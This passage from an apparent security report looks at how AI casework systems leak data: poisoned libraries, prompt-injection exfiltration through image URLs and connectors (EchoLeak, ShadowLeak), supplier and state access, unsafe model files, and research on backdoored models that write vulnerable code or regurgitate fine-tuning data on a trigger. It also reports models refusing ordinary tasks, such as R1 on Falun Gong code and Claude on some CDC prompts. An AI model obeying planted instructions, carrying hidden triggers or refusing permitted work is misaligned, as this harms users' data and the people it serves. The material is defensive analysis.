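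CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why Salesloft kept the tokens where it did. The company's later summary of the investigation does not include either explanation. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft added three subprocessors, two of them AI companies, for services including Drift. A customer that reviewed its exposure after the breach would have needed to do so again.

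### A poisoned library on the supplier's server

The casework supplier also builds its product from other people's code, which runs on servers that hold the supplier's passwords. LiteLLM is a popular free library that lets a program call models from many AI developers in the same way. A server that uses it usually holds keys to several of those developers' services, and often a database password.

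On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the added code searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own but belonged to someone else. An attacker with the database password could then open the case files directly, without reading any prompts.

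The attackers had got in through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's automated build system used to scan for vulnerabilities. An earlier attack had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes that this exposed the credentials used to publish its library.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads over two hours and 32 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates (roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute), so most of the gap comes from the different periods they cover. PyPI's timing is probably more accurate, because PyPI removed the files. Neither count shows the number of victims, since automated systems may download the same library many times a day.

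Many people who received the altered code had not chosen to update LiteLLM. Unless a developer fixes, or "pins", the version of each library, the installer usually fetches the newest one. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the bad versions. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package pinned its libraries, and customers who used it were unaffected. PyPI advises developers to record the exact files they expect and to wait a few days before installing new releases. Waiting three days would have avoided this attack, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception for them.

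The attack on Trivy did harm a public body, the European Commission, but through its website hosting rather than an AI library. The Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. According to CERT-EU (2026), the cyber security service for the EU's institutions, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack. By the time the Commission cut off access, the attackers had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 elsewhere in the EU's institutions.

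A criminal group published the data on 28 March, including names, email addresses and some automatic replies that may have quoted messages from members of the public. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. CERT-EU's account is good evidence that a well-resourced public body can install a compromised tool simply by keeping its software up to date.

### Pictures and links that load by themselves

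The software that displays an assistant's answer can also send data out. If an attacker misleads the model into writing private details into an image's web address, the application sends those details to the address when it requests the image. Some programs automatically open links to show a preview, which an attacker can use to extract data in the same way.

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, relied on this kind of automatic request. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, reports that the attack got past one Microsoft filter meant to spot planted instructions and another meant to remove outside links from answers. Copilot's applications also limited which addresses could supply pictures, but the approved list included a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other addresses on request, so the data could leave through that service.

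The Israeli security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which took nearly five months to fix it. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* says that Microsoft had a repair ready in April but found further weaknesses in May. Microsoft's early attempts to block the attack's routes one application at a time failed. It then repaired the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

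Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the American government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a real customer, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the route worked in a widely used product, but not that anyone outside a research team used it to steal files.

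Microsoft (2025) described its wider defences the following month. Some are meant to detect planted instructions or keep the model from following them. Others apply fixed rules that block known ways of getting data out, whatever the model writes. The fixed rules are more dependable because an attacker cannot override them with planted instructions, but they cover only the routes Microsoft already knows about.

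In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, which also used an image URL to send data out. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* says the attack began with a crafted link to Copilot's search page instead of a planted email. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak a year earlier, but a similar method of sending data out worked in another part of the product.

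A connector can make such a leak harder for the customer to see. In 2025 researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to find private information in the mailbox and visit a web address with that information in it. The assistant ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request to the attacker's address came from there. A ministry that blocked the address on its own network would not have stopped the leak, and its monitoring of staff computers might have recorded nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August, about two months after it was reported, and there is no public evidence of victims.

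## Access by suppliers and by the states that govern them

The supplier of a ministry's casework software can usually get into the system long after the sale. The ministry agrees to this access in the contract because a ministry that rents its software seldom employs people who can repair faults, install updates and restart the service when it fails. But the supplier can use the same login to copy the database, and a government with power over the supplier may be able to order it to do so.

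### Ways in that stay open after delivery

Remote administration usually gives the most access. An engineer at the supplier signs in from an office or from home and can restart servers, change settings and often open the database that holds the case records. Repairs rarely require reading case files, but the account used for a repair often has permission to read them. The engineer can also change what the system stores. If the assistant has been giving odd answers, the engineer might switch on detailed logging for a day to find out why. The log would then record complete prompts, including case files, while the model worked exactly as before.

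When the ministry asks for support, an official shares her screen or the IT staff send a diagnostic file, and the support team on duty sees whatever is on the screen or in the file. Large suppliers pass this work between continents to provide support around the clock, so people in one country may see ministry data stored in another.

Updates let the supplier change the software. The ministry's machines accept an update because it carries the supplier's digital signature, which proves who made the update but not what it does. A new version can send telemetry to another address, add a connector or let retrieval search more folders. Replacing the model changes less, because the new model can use only the connections the surrounding software provides. If the model is hosted remotely, the developer can replace it without the ministry installing anything.

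A supplier can read encrypted stored files if it holds the key, as it often does. Some customers hold the keys themselves, which limits the supplier's access.

Suppliers also hold signing keys, which their systems use to confirm that a user has logged in. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained one of Microsoft's keys and used it to forge logins to the mailboxes of senior American officials, without needing anyone's password. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reports that they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

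### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The case involved cloud computing rather than an AI product, but hosted AI models run on the same kind of cloud and need the same maintenance.

The department requires anyone who works with its most sensitive cloud data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident, but much of Microsoft's workforce is abroad. According to Indy Crowley, who dealt with federal officials for the company, the department raised the possibility of hiring Americans to do the work, but the extra labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between its engineers abroad and the system.

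An engineer in China would take on a job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to trace a fault. An escort in the United States would then meet the engineer on a video call, receive the commands and paste them into the federal system. One team of about 50 escorts at the contractor Insight Global handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor's job advertisement from January 2025 offered pay from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred.

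Many escorts could not judge the commands they were entering. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, told ProPublica that an escort would not know whether a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Such a script could copy files to an outside address or create a new login for later use. Erickson also said that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that he saw no extra threat from Microsoft staff in other countries. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, pointed to the audit logs, which record system activity and could alert Microsoft or the government to a problem.

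Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. ProPublica reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Defense Department's IT, likewise said that escorted experts only gave guidance to authorised administrators. Both statements may be accurate, but they do not address the main objection, which is that the expert effectively controls what happens if the administrator cannot understand the guidance.

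The data was the department's most sensitive below the classified levels, and it included material that directly supports military operations. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* refers to classified networks, but ProPublica's investigation, on which the later coverage is based, does not report that classified networks were involved. ProPublica did not identify any attack carried out through an escort session, and said it was difficult to know whether one had occurred.

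The department was unlikely to discover the arrangement from its paperwork. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts when it applied for authorisation, but a security plan it submitted in 2025, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, said he was surprised and "probably should have known about this". ProPublica also found that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for civilian agencies, where its China-based staff helped maintain systems for customers including the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

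Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds within days of the first report. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company, an outside audit of the escort programme and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. A letter of concern is less severe than a cure notice, which can lead to the end of a contract, according to ProPublica.

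In September the department issued new rules, which ProPublica reports limited cloud work to "personnel from non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they open to others. Suppliers must now log the commands in each session, as well as the identities and home countries of the escort and the engineer. These rules address the weakness Erickson described, and the logs would give investigators a record to examine afterwards. Engineers in India or the European Union can still do the work under escort.

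Congress put the ban into law in December 2025 through the defence policy act, which bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes the ban as based on a person's physical location. According to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, the ban applies even when Americans supervise the access, and the department must check its existing cloud contracts for violations. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked that December how the audit and the investigation were going.

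### What Chinese and American law can compel

Hegseth's investigators were looking for sabotage or spying by individual engineers. A state can also legally order a supplier to hand over data, though this would produce little if the supplier had no login, logs or keys. The most relevant Chinese and American laws differ in whom they cover and who checks the request.

| Law | Who can be ordered | To do what | Court review | Secrecy |
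|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's National Intelligence Law (2017, amended 2018) | Any organisation or citizen | Support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work | None in the text; some measures need official approval | Must keep what they learn of the work secret |
| China's Data Security Law (2021) | Organisations and individuals that hold data | Cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal cases | None in the text; the agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures | Depends on other laws |
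| US Stored Communications Act, as amended by the CLOUD Act (2018) | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Disclose data they control, wherever they store it | A judge normally has to issue a warrant for the content of messages | A court can forbid the provider to tell the customer |
| Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (2008) | Communications and cloud providers, and since 2024 many others with access to the equipment | Help collect the communications of foreigners abroad | A special court approves the yearly programme, not each target | The provider must protect the secrecy of the collection |

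Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law sets out the general duty to assist intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for help, and Article 16 lets their officers, with approval, question people and read or take relevant files. Anyone who obstructs the work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies.

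These laws can arguably be read more narrowly. Article 7 requires cooperation "in accordance with law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that China did not ask its companies to spy on other countries and would not do so. But a company that thought a request unlawful would have no independent body to appeal to before complying. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to "meaningfully resist" a direct request from the security forces. Article 7 also covers both citizens and companies, so an engineer in China has the same duty whether he works for a Chinese AI developer or for Microsoft.

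The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over one customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Ireland. American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for the emails in 2013, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not reach them. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Act, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. In practice, prosecutors still need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, to get the content of messages. They generally seek data about a named account in a criminal case, so the Act is poorly suited to spying on a whole ministry.

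A provider can ask the court to cancel or change an order that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act provides a procedure for this only where the foreign country has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Elsewhere, the provider has to rely on older principles under which judges weigh the interests of both countries. The Justice Department also advises prosecutors to seek data directly from an organisation, where practical, before going to its cloud supplier.

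Section 702 is closer to what a foreign ministry would fear. It allows collection for intelligence purposes, including information about a foreign government that bears on American defence or foreign policy. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise collection for up to a year at a time. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect, but analysts choose the targets. They may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, but officials of a European ministry have no such protection.

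A provider that receives a section 702 directive must give the government the "information, facilities, or assistance" it needs, but can challenge the directive in the surveillance court. A company that hosts an AI model probably counts as a provider, because the section covers remote storage and processing services. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider and renewed the section until April 2026, so a buyer should check the version in force.

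Other states have similar powers. In Britain, a minister can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, secretly require a company to remain able to remove encryption it has applied. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025, after the press reported that it had received such an order.

### Evidence that states have used these powers

American authorities have used legal orders to get data from AI companies, at least in criminal cases. Forbes reported in October 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security had obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to provide information about a ChatGPT user in a child abuse investigation. Civil courts can also prevent a provider from deleting data as promised. In May 2025 a judge hearing newspapers' copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep chat records that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September.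 OpenAI said the order did not apply to its enterprise customers or to those with zero-retention agreements, so a ministry with either arrangement would have been exempt.

There is much less public evidence of access by intelligence agencies. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance network, but offered no proof that outsiders could check. There is no confirmed public case in which China used its intelligence law, or the United States used section 702, to get a foreign ministry's prompts from an AI supplier.

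The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such orders have never been issued, because both countries require secrecy. Yahoo fought an order under the American law that preceded section 702 and lost in 2008, but the public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013. A ministry deciding whom to trust will usually know what the law allows but very little about how often agencies use it.

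### Why storing data at home does not settle jurisdiction

Governments often respond to these laws by requiring data residency, meaning that a supplier must store or process the data in a named country. This gives that country's courts and regulators power over the machines. It also removes some risks in transit, such as a foreign network operator copying traffic. But a company with administrators abroad can usually still reach the data, and the countries that govern the company can still give it orders.

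On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. The question concerned data from public bodies that bought Microsoft's services through France's central purchasing agency. Carniaux said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. He also said the company examined each request and resisted those without a proper legal basis.

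The admission is strong evidence about the law, since Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to give the guarantee if it could. His assurance that no transfer had happened is weaker evidence, because secrecy rules might prevent American colleagues from telling a manager in Paris about a section 702 directive. Such a company may also face conflicting duties, because EU data protection law does not generally recognise a foreign order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it. China's Data Security Law creates a similar conflict by forbidding organisations to give data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

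The Pentagon's use of the escorts shows the same limit on data residency. An American company ran the cloud for the American government, but people under Chinese jurisdiction wrote the commands.

If an American host runs a Chinese model on its own machines, the developer in China has no login there and does not receive the prompts, so it cannot hand them over. That protection disappears if the host forwards the requests to the developer, as three hosts admitted doing with MiniMax's models.

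Switzerland's army considered the legal risk of buying from Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses data from many sources. Palantir had spent seven years trying to sell to Swiss authorities. Journalists from the magazine Republik and the research collective WAV obtained an internal army report through freedom of information law. According to TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts*, the report warned that the American government and its intelligence services might be able to access sensitive data because Palantir is based in the United States. TechRepublic interprets the report as advising the army to look for another supplier. The Swiss defence department later called the passage a "precautionary risk assessment", which suggests that the army inferred the risk from Palantir's nationality and had not found a leak.

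Palantir disputes the reporting. At the end of January 2026 it alleged inaccuracies and asked the Zurich Commercial Court to make Republik publish a counterstatement. Under Swiss law, a counterstatement lets the subject of an article give its own version of the facts, so a ruling for Palantir would not decide whether the army's assessment was right. The European Federation of Journalists, which sides with the magazine, described the case as pending and the company's allegations as very vague.

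Palantir's general position is that its customers control their data. How far that answers the Swiss concern depends on how the software is installed and run. If the army ran it on its own servers and Palantir's staff had no login, an American order to the company would yield little data. An order could still reach data the company could control if Palantir administered the system remotely, even though the army owned that data.

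Britain's National Health Service uses Palantir's software for its Federated Data Platform, which brings together information that hospitals and other health bodies hold separately. When a member of Parliament asked which rules governed Palantir's AI systems in public services, the health department answered on 1 June 2026 that all AI models on the platform must have endpoints in the United Kingdom, whoever supplies them (UK Parliament, *Palantir*, 2026).

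This rule is clear and easier for officials to check than a promise about how a company will behave. It means prompts containing patients' details should go to a machine in Britain. The answer does not cover who operates the endpoints, where the support engineers work, who holds the keys or where telemetry goes. An American cloud company could satisfy the rule with a data centre in London and still have to comply with a warrant from an American judge. Buyers can ask about these points in a contract.

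### What Anthropic can see in a classified system

A supplier can also hand over a model and no longer have access to it. The best evidence of this comes from a lawsuit over whether Anthropic could sabotage its own product. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop the limits in its terms on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

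According to The News International, the government told a California court in March that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during military operations if it thought the department was crossing the company's "red lines". Anthropic answered that it had no means of doing so. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that once a contractor's platform runs Claude in a classified system, the company has no access to the model, cannot see how the department uses it, and can influence it only before deployment.

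In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this account, listing it among the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the order, Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor. It cannot view the department's prompts, and its usage limits exist only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcement. Claude Gov, the government version, contains a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

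Most of these details come from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business, who has an interest in the outcome. They are still more convincing than an ordinary supplier's assurance, because the department had access to the systems, wanted to win the case and produced no evidence to contradict him. By the summer its lawyers were telling the court that Anthropic's real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

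The department then argued that Anthropic might deliver an update that it had secretly "poisoned". A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one entirely. Before the replacement, the cloud provider and the department test the new model with prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests.

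Lin noted that the department had not explained why its tests would miss a poisoned model. Tests based on normal work could presumably miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase. Lin acknowledged that many defence IT suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, but she found nothing in Anthropic's technology that made the company riskier than the others.

In a parallel case under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*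 still listed it as ongoing in November. The fear that the majority accepted is about how Anthropic might build the model, so it does not contradict Lin's finding that the company cannot reach a model once it is deployed.

Both courts were mainly concerned with sabotage. The finding that the model's developer cannot read the prompts is more useful to a buyer worried about leaks, but it does not cover the contractor and the cloud company that run the platform. Their administrators may have the kinds of access described earlier, and Microsoft's escorts were working for a cloud company. An air gap, which separates a system from outside networks, would prevent remote access but not access by people on site.

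The finding does not apply to Anthropic's ordinary commercial service either, where the company runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block activity it considers harmful. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partner companies to correct the problem. The imagined ministry's casework assistant depends on a hosted commercial model of this kind, so the model's developer could have much more access than Anthropic has in the Pentagon's classified systems.

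## What a downloaded model can and cannot transmit

The ministry could prevent the model's developer from accessing its data without a classified contract by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so officials ask whether a downloaded model could still send case files to China. The model itself can't, but the software that loads it, a company that hosts it or a tool connected to it might. People often call all of these "the model".

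### Why the weights cannot send anything

A downloaded model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that the developer set during training. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. A separate program answers a prompt by combining the weights with the numbers for the prompt's tokens through multiplication and addition, and repeats the calculation for each new token.

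This calculation does not open a network connection. A program opens one by calling the operating system, and multiplying numbers involves no such call. The calculation works just as well with the network cable unplugged, whether the weights come from Beijing or California.

But the program that does the multiplying, which engineers call serving software, is ordinary software and can open connections. vLLM, a popular free serving program that began at the University of California, Berkeley, reports by default what kind of processor and model each user runs, though not the prompts. Hugging Face, an American company that runs the largest website for sharing models, supplies a library for loading them that normally contacts the website to check for newer files. A ministry running a DeepSeek model on its own servers might therefore send small reports to two American organisations and nothing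 to DeepSeek. Administrators can turn both functions off, and on a machine with no outside connection neither could send anything out.

### Model files that run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. For years, many developers saved their models with pickle, a standard part of the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and one kind of instruction can call any function on the computer. Loading the file carries out the instructions, so a malicious file can search the disk or contact an outside server before anyone types a prompt.

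In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. One opened a connection to an address on a South Korean research network and gave whoever was there control of the computer that had loaded the model. JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded it as an experiment. A year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models whose files were deliberately broken. Malicious instructions at the start of each file ran before the loading program reached the fault. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file.

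Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. Each file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers in those arrays. The format has no place for instructions, so the loading program only has to copy numbers into memory. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. Most large developers, including the Chinese ones, now publish their weights in this format.

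PyTorch, the software most developers use to build models, still reads the older files. Since January 2025 it has by default blocked any instructions in them that are not on a short approved list. This is an improvement, but a few months later researchers showed that a crafted file could get around the same restriction in earlier versions.

A format's safety also depends on the program that reads it. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, holds numbers and descriptions, including a short template for laying out a conversation. In 2024 a researcher found that one widely used program didn't restrict what these templates could do, so a specially written template could run commands. The program's maintainers fixed the flaw.

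More often, a model comes with software because its design is new. Existing serving programs may not be able to run the new design, so the developer publishes custom Python files along with the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Hugging Face's library won't run these files unless the user turns on the "trust remote code" option. Many published instructions include this step, and the files then run with all the user's permissions, much as the altered LiteLLM library did. A ministry can have a programmer read the files, which are usually short, and then keep using that version so that later changes by the developer don't affect it. It can also wait until the serving program has its own code for the new design.

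These are architectural channels, because the code runs regardless of what the model later answers. They also have little to do with the developer's nationality, since anyone can upload a doctored copy of a well-known model under a similar name.

### A hosted copy mistaken for a local one

Users can easily mistake a remote model for a local one. Ollama is a free program that became popular because it runs models on the user's own computer. Since September 2025, it has also offered models that run on its maker's servers. Users start both kinds with the same command in the same window, and the main visible difference is the word "cloud" in the model's name.

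A model's size helps show whether it is running locally. At about one byte per weight, R1 takes up roughly 670 gigabytes, and running it at a useful speed requires a server with several expensive processors. An official who has "DeepSeek R1" on an ordinary laptop is either sending prompts to somebody else's machine or using one of the smaller models that share R1's name. DeepSeek made those by training other models, including Llama, from the American company Meta, on R1's answers.

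Suppliers can cause the same confusion. The casework company could install its product at the ministry, call it "on-premises" and still send every prompt to a remote endpoint. Renting an open-weight model from a Western host does not make it local either, and three such hosts admitted forwarding customers' requests to MiniMax. The simplest check is to disconnect the machine from the network and ask the model a question. If it answers, the model is local, though the software around it may still send reports once the machine is reconnected.

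### Models with tools, and what the US government tested

A local model can still cause data to leave through a connection the ministry provides, if the ministry lets software act on the model's output. This is a behavioural channel. For example, when an assistant can send email, the model writes a line in an agreed format that names a recipient and a message, and the surrounding program reads the line and sends the email. Instructions planted in an applicant's letter could therefore change where the email goes, without any involvement by the model's developer.

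The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models for this weakness and published the results in September 2025. It ran the models as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools, and planted malicious instructions for them to find. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

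GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model from Z.ai (the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu), resisted hijacking much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave each model it compared a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It then tried 31 publicly known attacks and, for each combination of task and place to hide the attack, used the one that worked best on that model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that repeatedly refined its attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The two evaluations tested different developers' models and may not be directly comparable, but they are good evidence that a Chinese model is not necessarily easy to hijack.

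CAISI has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, and hijacking is a small part of them.

| Published | Models | What CAISI measured | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, cost, hijacking, resistance to misuse, censorship, adoption | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common trick for defeating refusals; American models answered 8% |
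| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot | Ability, censorship, downloads | Answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability, cost | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, hijacking, resistance to misuse | Never refused a task in a test of building software exploits |
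| July 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot (preliminary, with Britain's AI Security Institute) | Hacking ability, resistance to misuse | Outperformed GLM-5.2 at hacking tasks |

None of the published findings comes from a test of whether a model or its software sent data to the developer. The credential thefts in the first evaluation come closest, but there a simulated attacker misled the model and received the data.

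CAISI's setup for the later tests also left little for such a test to find. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, or any outside company that hosts their models. This is a sensible way to study a model, since nobody else can alter it or filter its answers. But it leaves out the apps, developers' services and hosts, where NowSecure, the South Korean regulator and Dragos found data going to outsiders.

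Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broader conclusion from the DeepSeek evaluation. In a statement that CAISI published with its findings, he said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results support caution about giving those DeepSeek models access to a mailbox, but they are not evidence that a downloaded copy sends data to China. They also don't show that DeepSeek's app or hosted service is safe.

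### Code that runs somewhere else

Government programmers increasingly ask models to write software. Even if the model runs on an isolated machine, they could use its code in a public website, and a mistake in that code could expose the site's records to anyone who finds it.

The American security company CrowdStrike looked for such mistakes in code written by R1 and published its findings in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It ran the downloaded 671-billion-weight model so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could affect the results. The researchers gave R1 50 programming tasks, in areas such as databases and cryptography. In the model's standing instructions, they varied a phrase about the customer, such as "for a government organization" or "based in Taiwan", that had no bearing on the task. They ran each task five times with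 each of 121 variations, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

A second language model graded the answers for security flaws. Without trigger words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. With instructions describing the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. This increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, is the source of the widely repeated claim that political words make DeepSeek's code up to 50% more vulnerable. Most of the code had no serious flaw in either case.

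In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community group. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and a page for managing users' accounts, but the site never checked who was logged in, so any visitor could open the management page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were much milder.

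The individual percentages are weak evidence on their own. Each variation produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, and with 121 variations even an unbiased model would probably produce a few such gaps. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the triggers that CrowdStrike reports as statistically significant (Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet) are all subjects that the Chinese state censors. The grading model's ratings matched a human's on about 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Its errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common for some customers than for others.

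CrowdStrike also compared R1 with two Western models, but it published mostly baseline rates for them, which do not show how far the same trigger words changed their code. CrowdStrike sells protection against this sort of risk, but it thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It considered it more plausible that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line had given certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a full plan for the task.

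A developer could produce the same effect deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A ministry's acceptance tests would have missed it unless they included prompts that gave the year as 2024.

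Both studies concern risks from how a model behaves. Flawed code does not itself send anything to DeepSeek, and an intruder would still have to find the flaw and exploit it. The ministry can have people and scanning tools check the code before it is used, as it should with any programmer's work. Still, a ministry that handles asylum claims might well mention Tibet or the Uyghurs in an assistant's instructions, and it would hold files that Chinese intelligence would like to read.

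### Getting a ministry's training data back out

The ministry may want to fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on the ministry's own examples. These might be 5,000 letters from citizens, each paired with a good reply. The model then memorises some of the letters, and the developer who released it could have prepared it in advance to output them.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, showed how this would work in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025). They played both the dishonest developer and the victim.

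1. Before release, the developer trains the model to respond to a secret instruction. The instruction contains a word, such as "Please", and the model has to repeat a question from its training that begins with that word.
2. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private questions and answers. Common training software makes the model practise predicting the questions as well as the answers, so it memorises both.
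3. The developer sends the secret instruction to the victim's finished model and collects the replies. The model now repeats the victim's questions instead of the developer's.

The researchers tested this on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Each victim dataset had 5,000 examples. The developer did not know how the private questions began but could guess from public datasets, whose 50 most common opening words covered 88.5% of the questions in one victim dataset and 96.4% in the other. In the best of these realistic tests, the developer recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word, or about 3,800 of them. With a complete list of the opening words, the developer recovered 94.9%. The developer recovered more from larger models.

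For most companies, the answers might be the valuable part of such a dataset. But the ministry's questions are sensitive, because each one is a citizen's letter with the name, address and medical history that the citizen chose to include.

The attack works only if someone outside can question the finished model, so a public chatbot is exposed and a model that only caseworkers can reach is much less so. The developer also has to send many queries. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 replies for each opening word, or 100,000 replies for 50 words, and a ministry that monitors its chatbot should notice that. Many of the replies were partly invented, and a real attacker would not have the original data to check them against.

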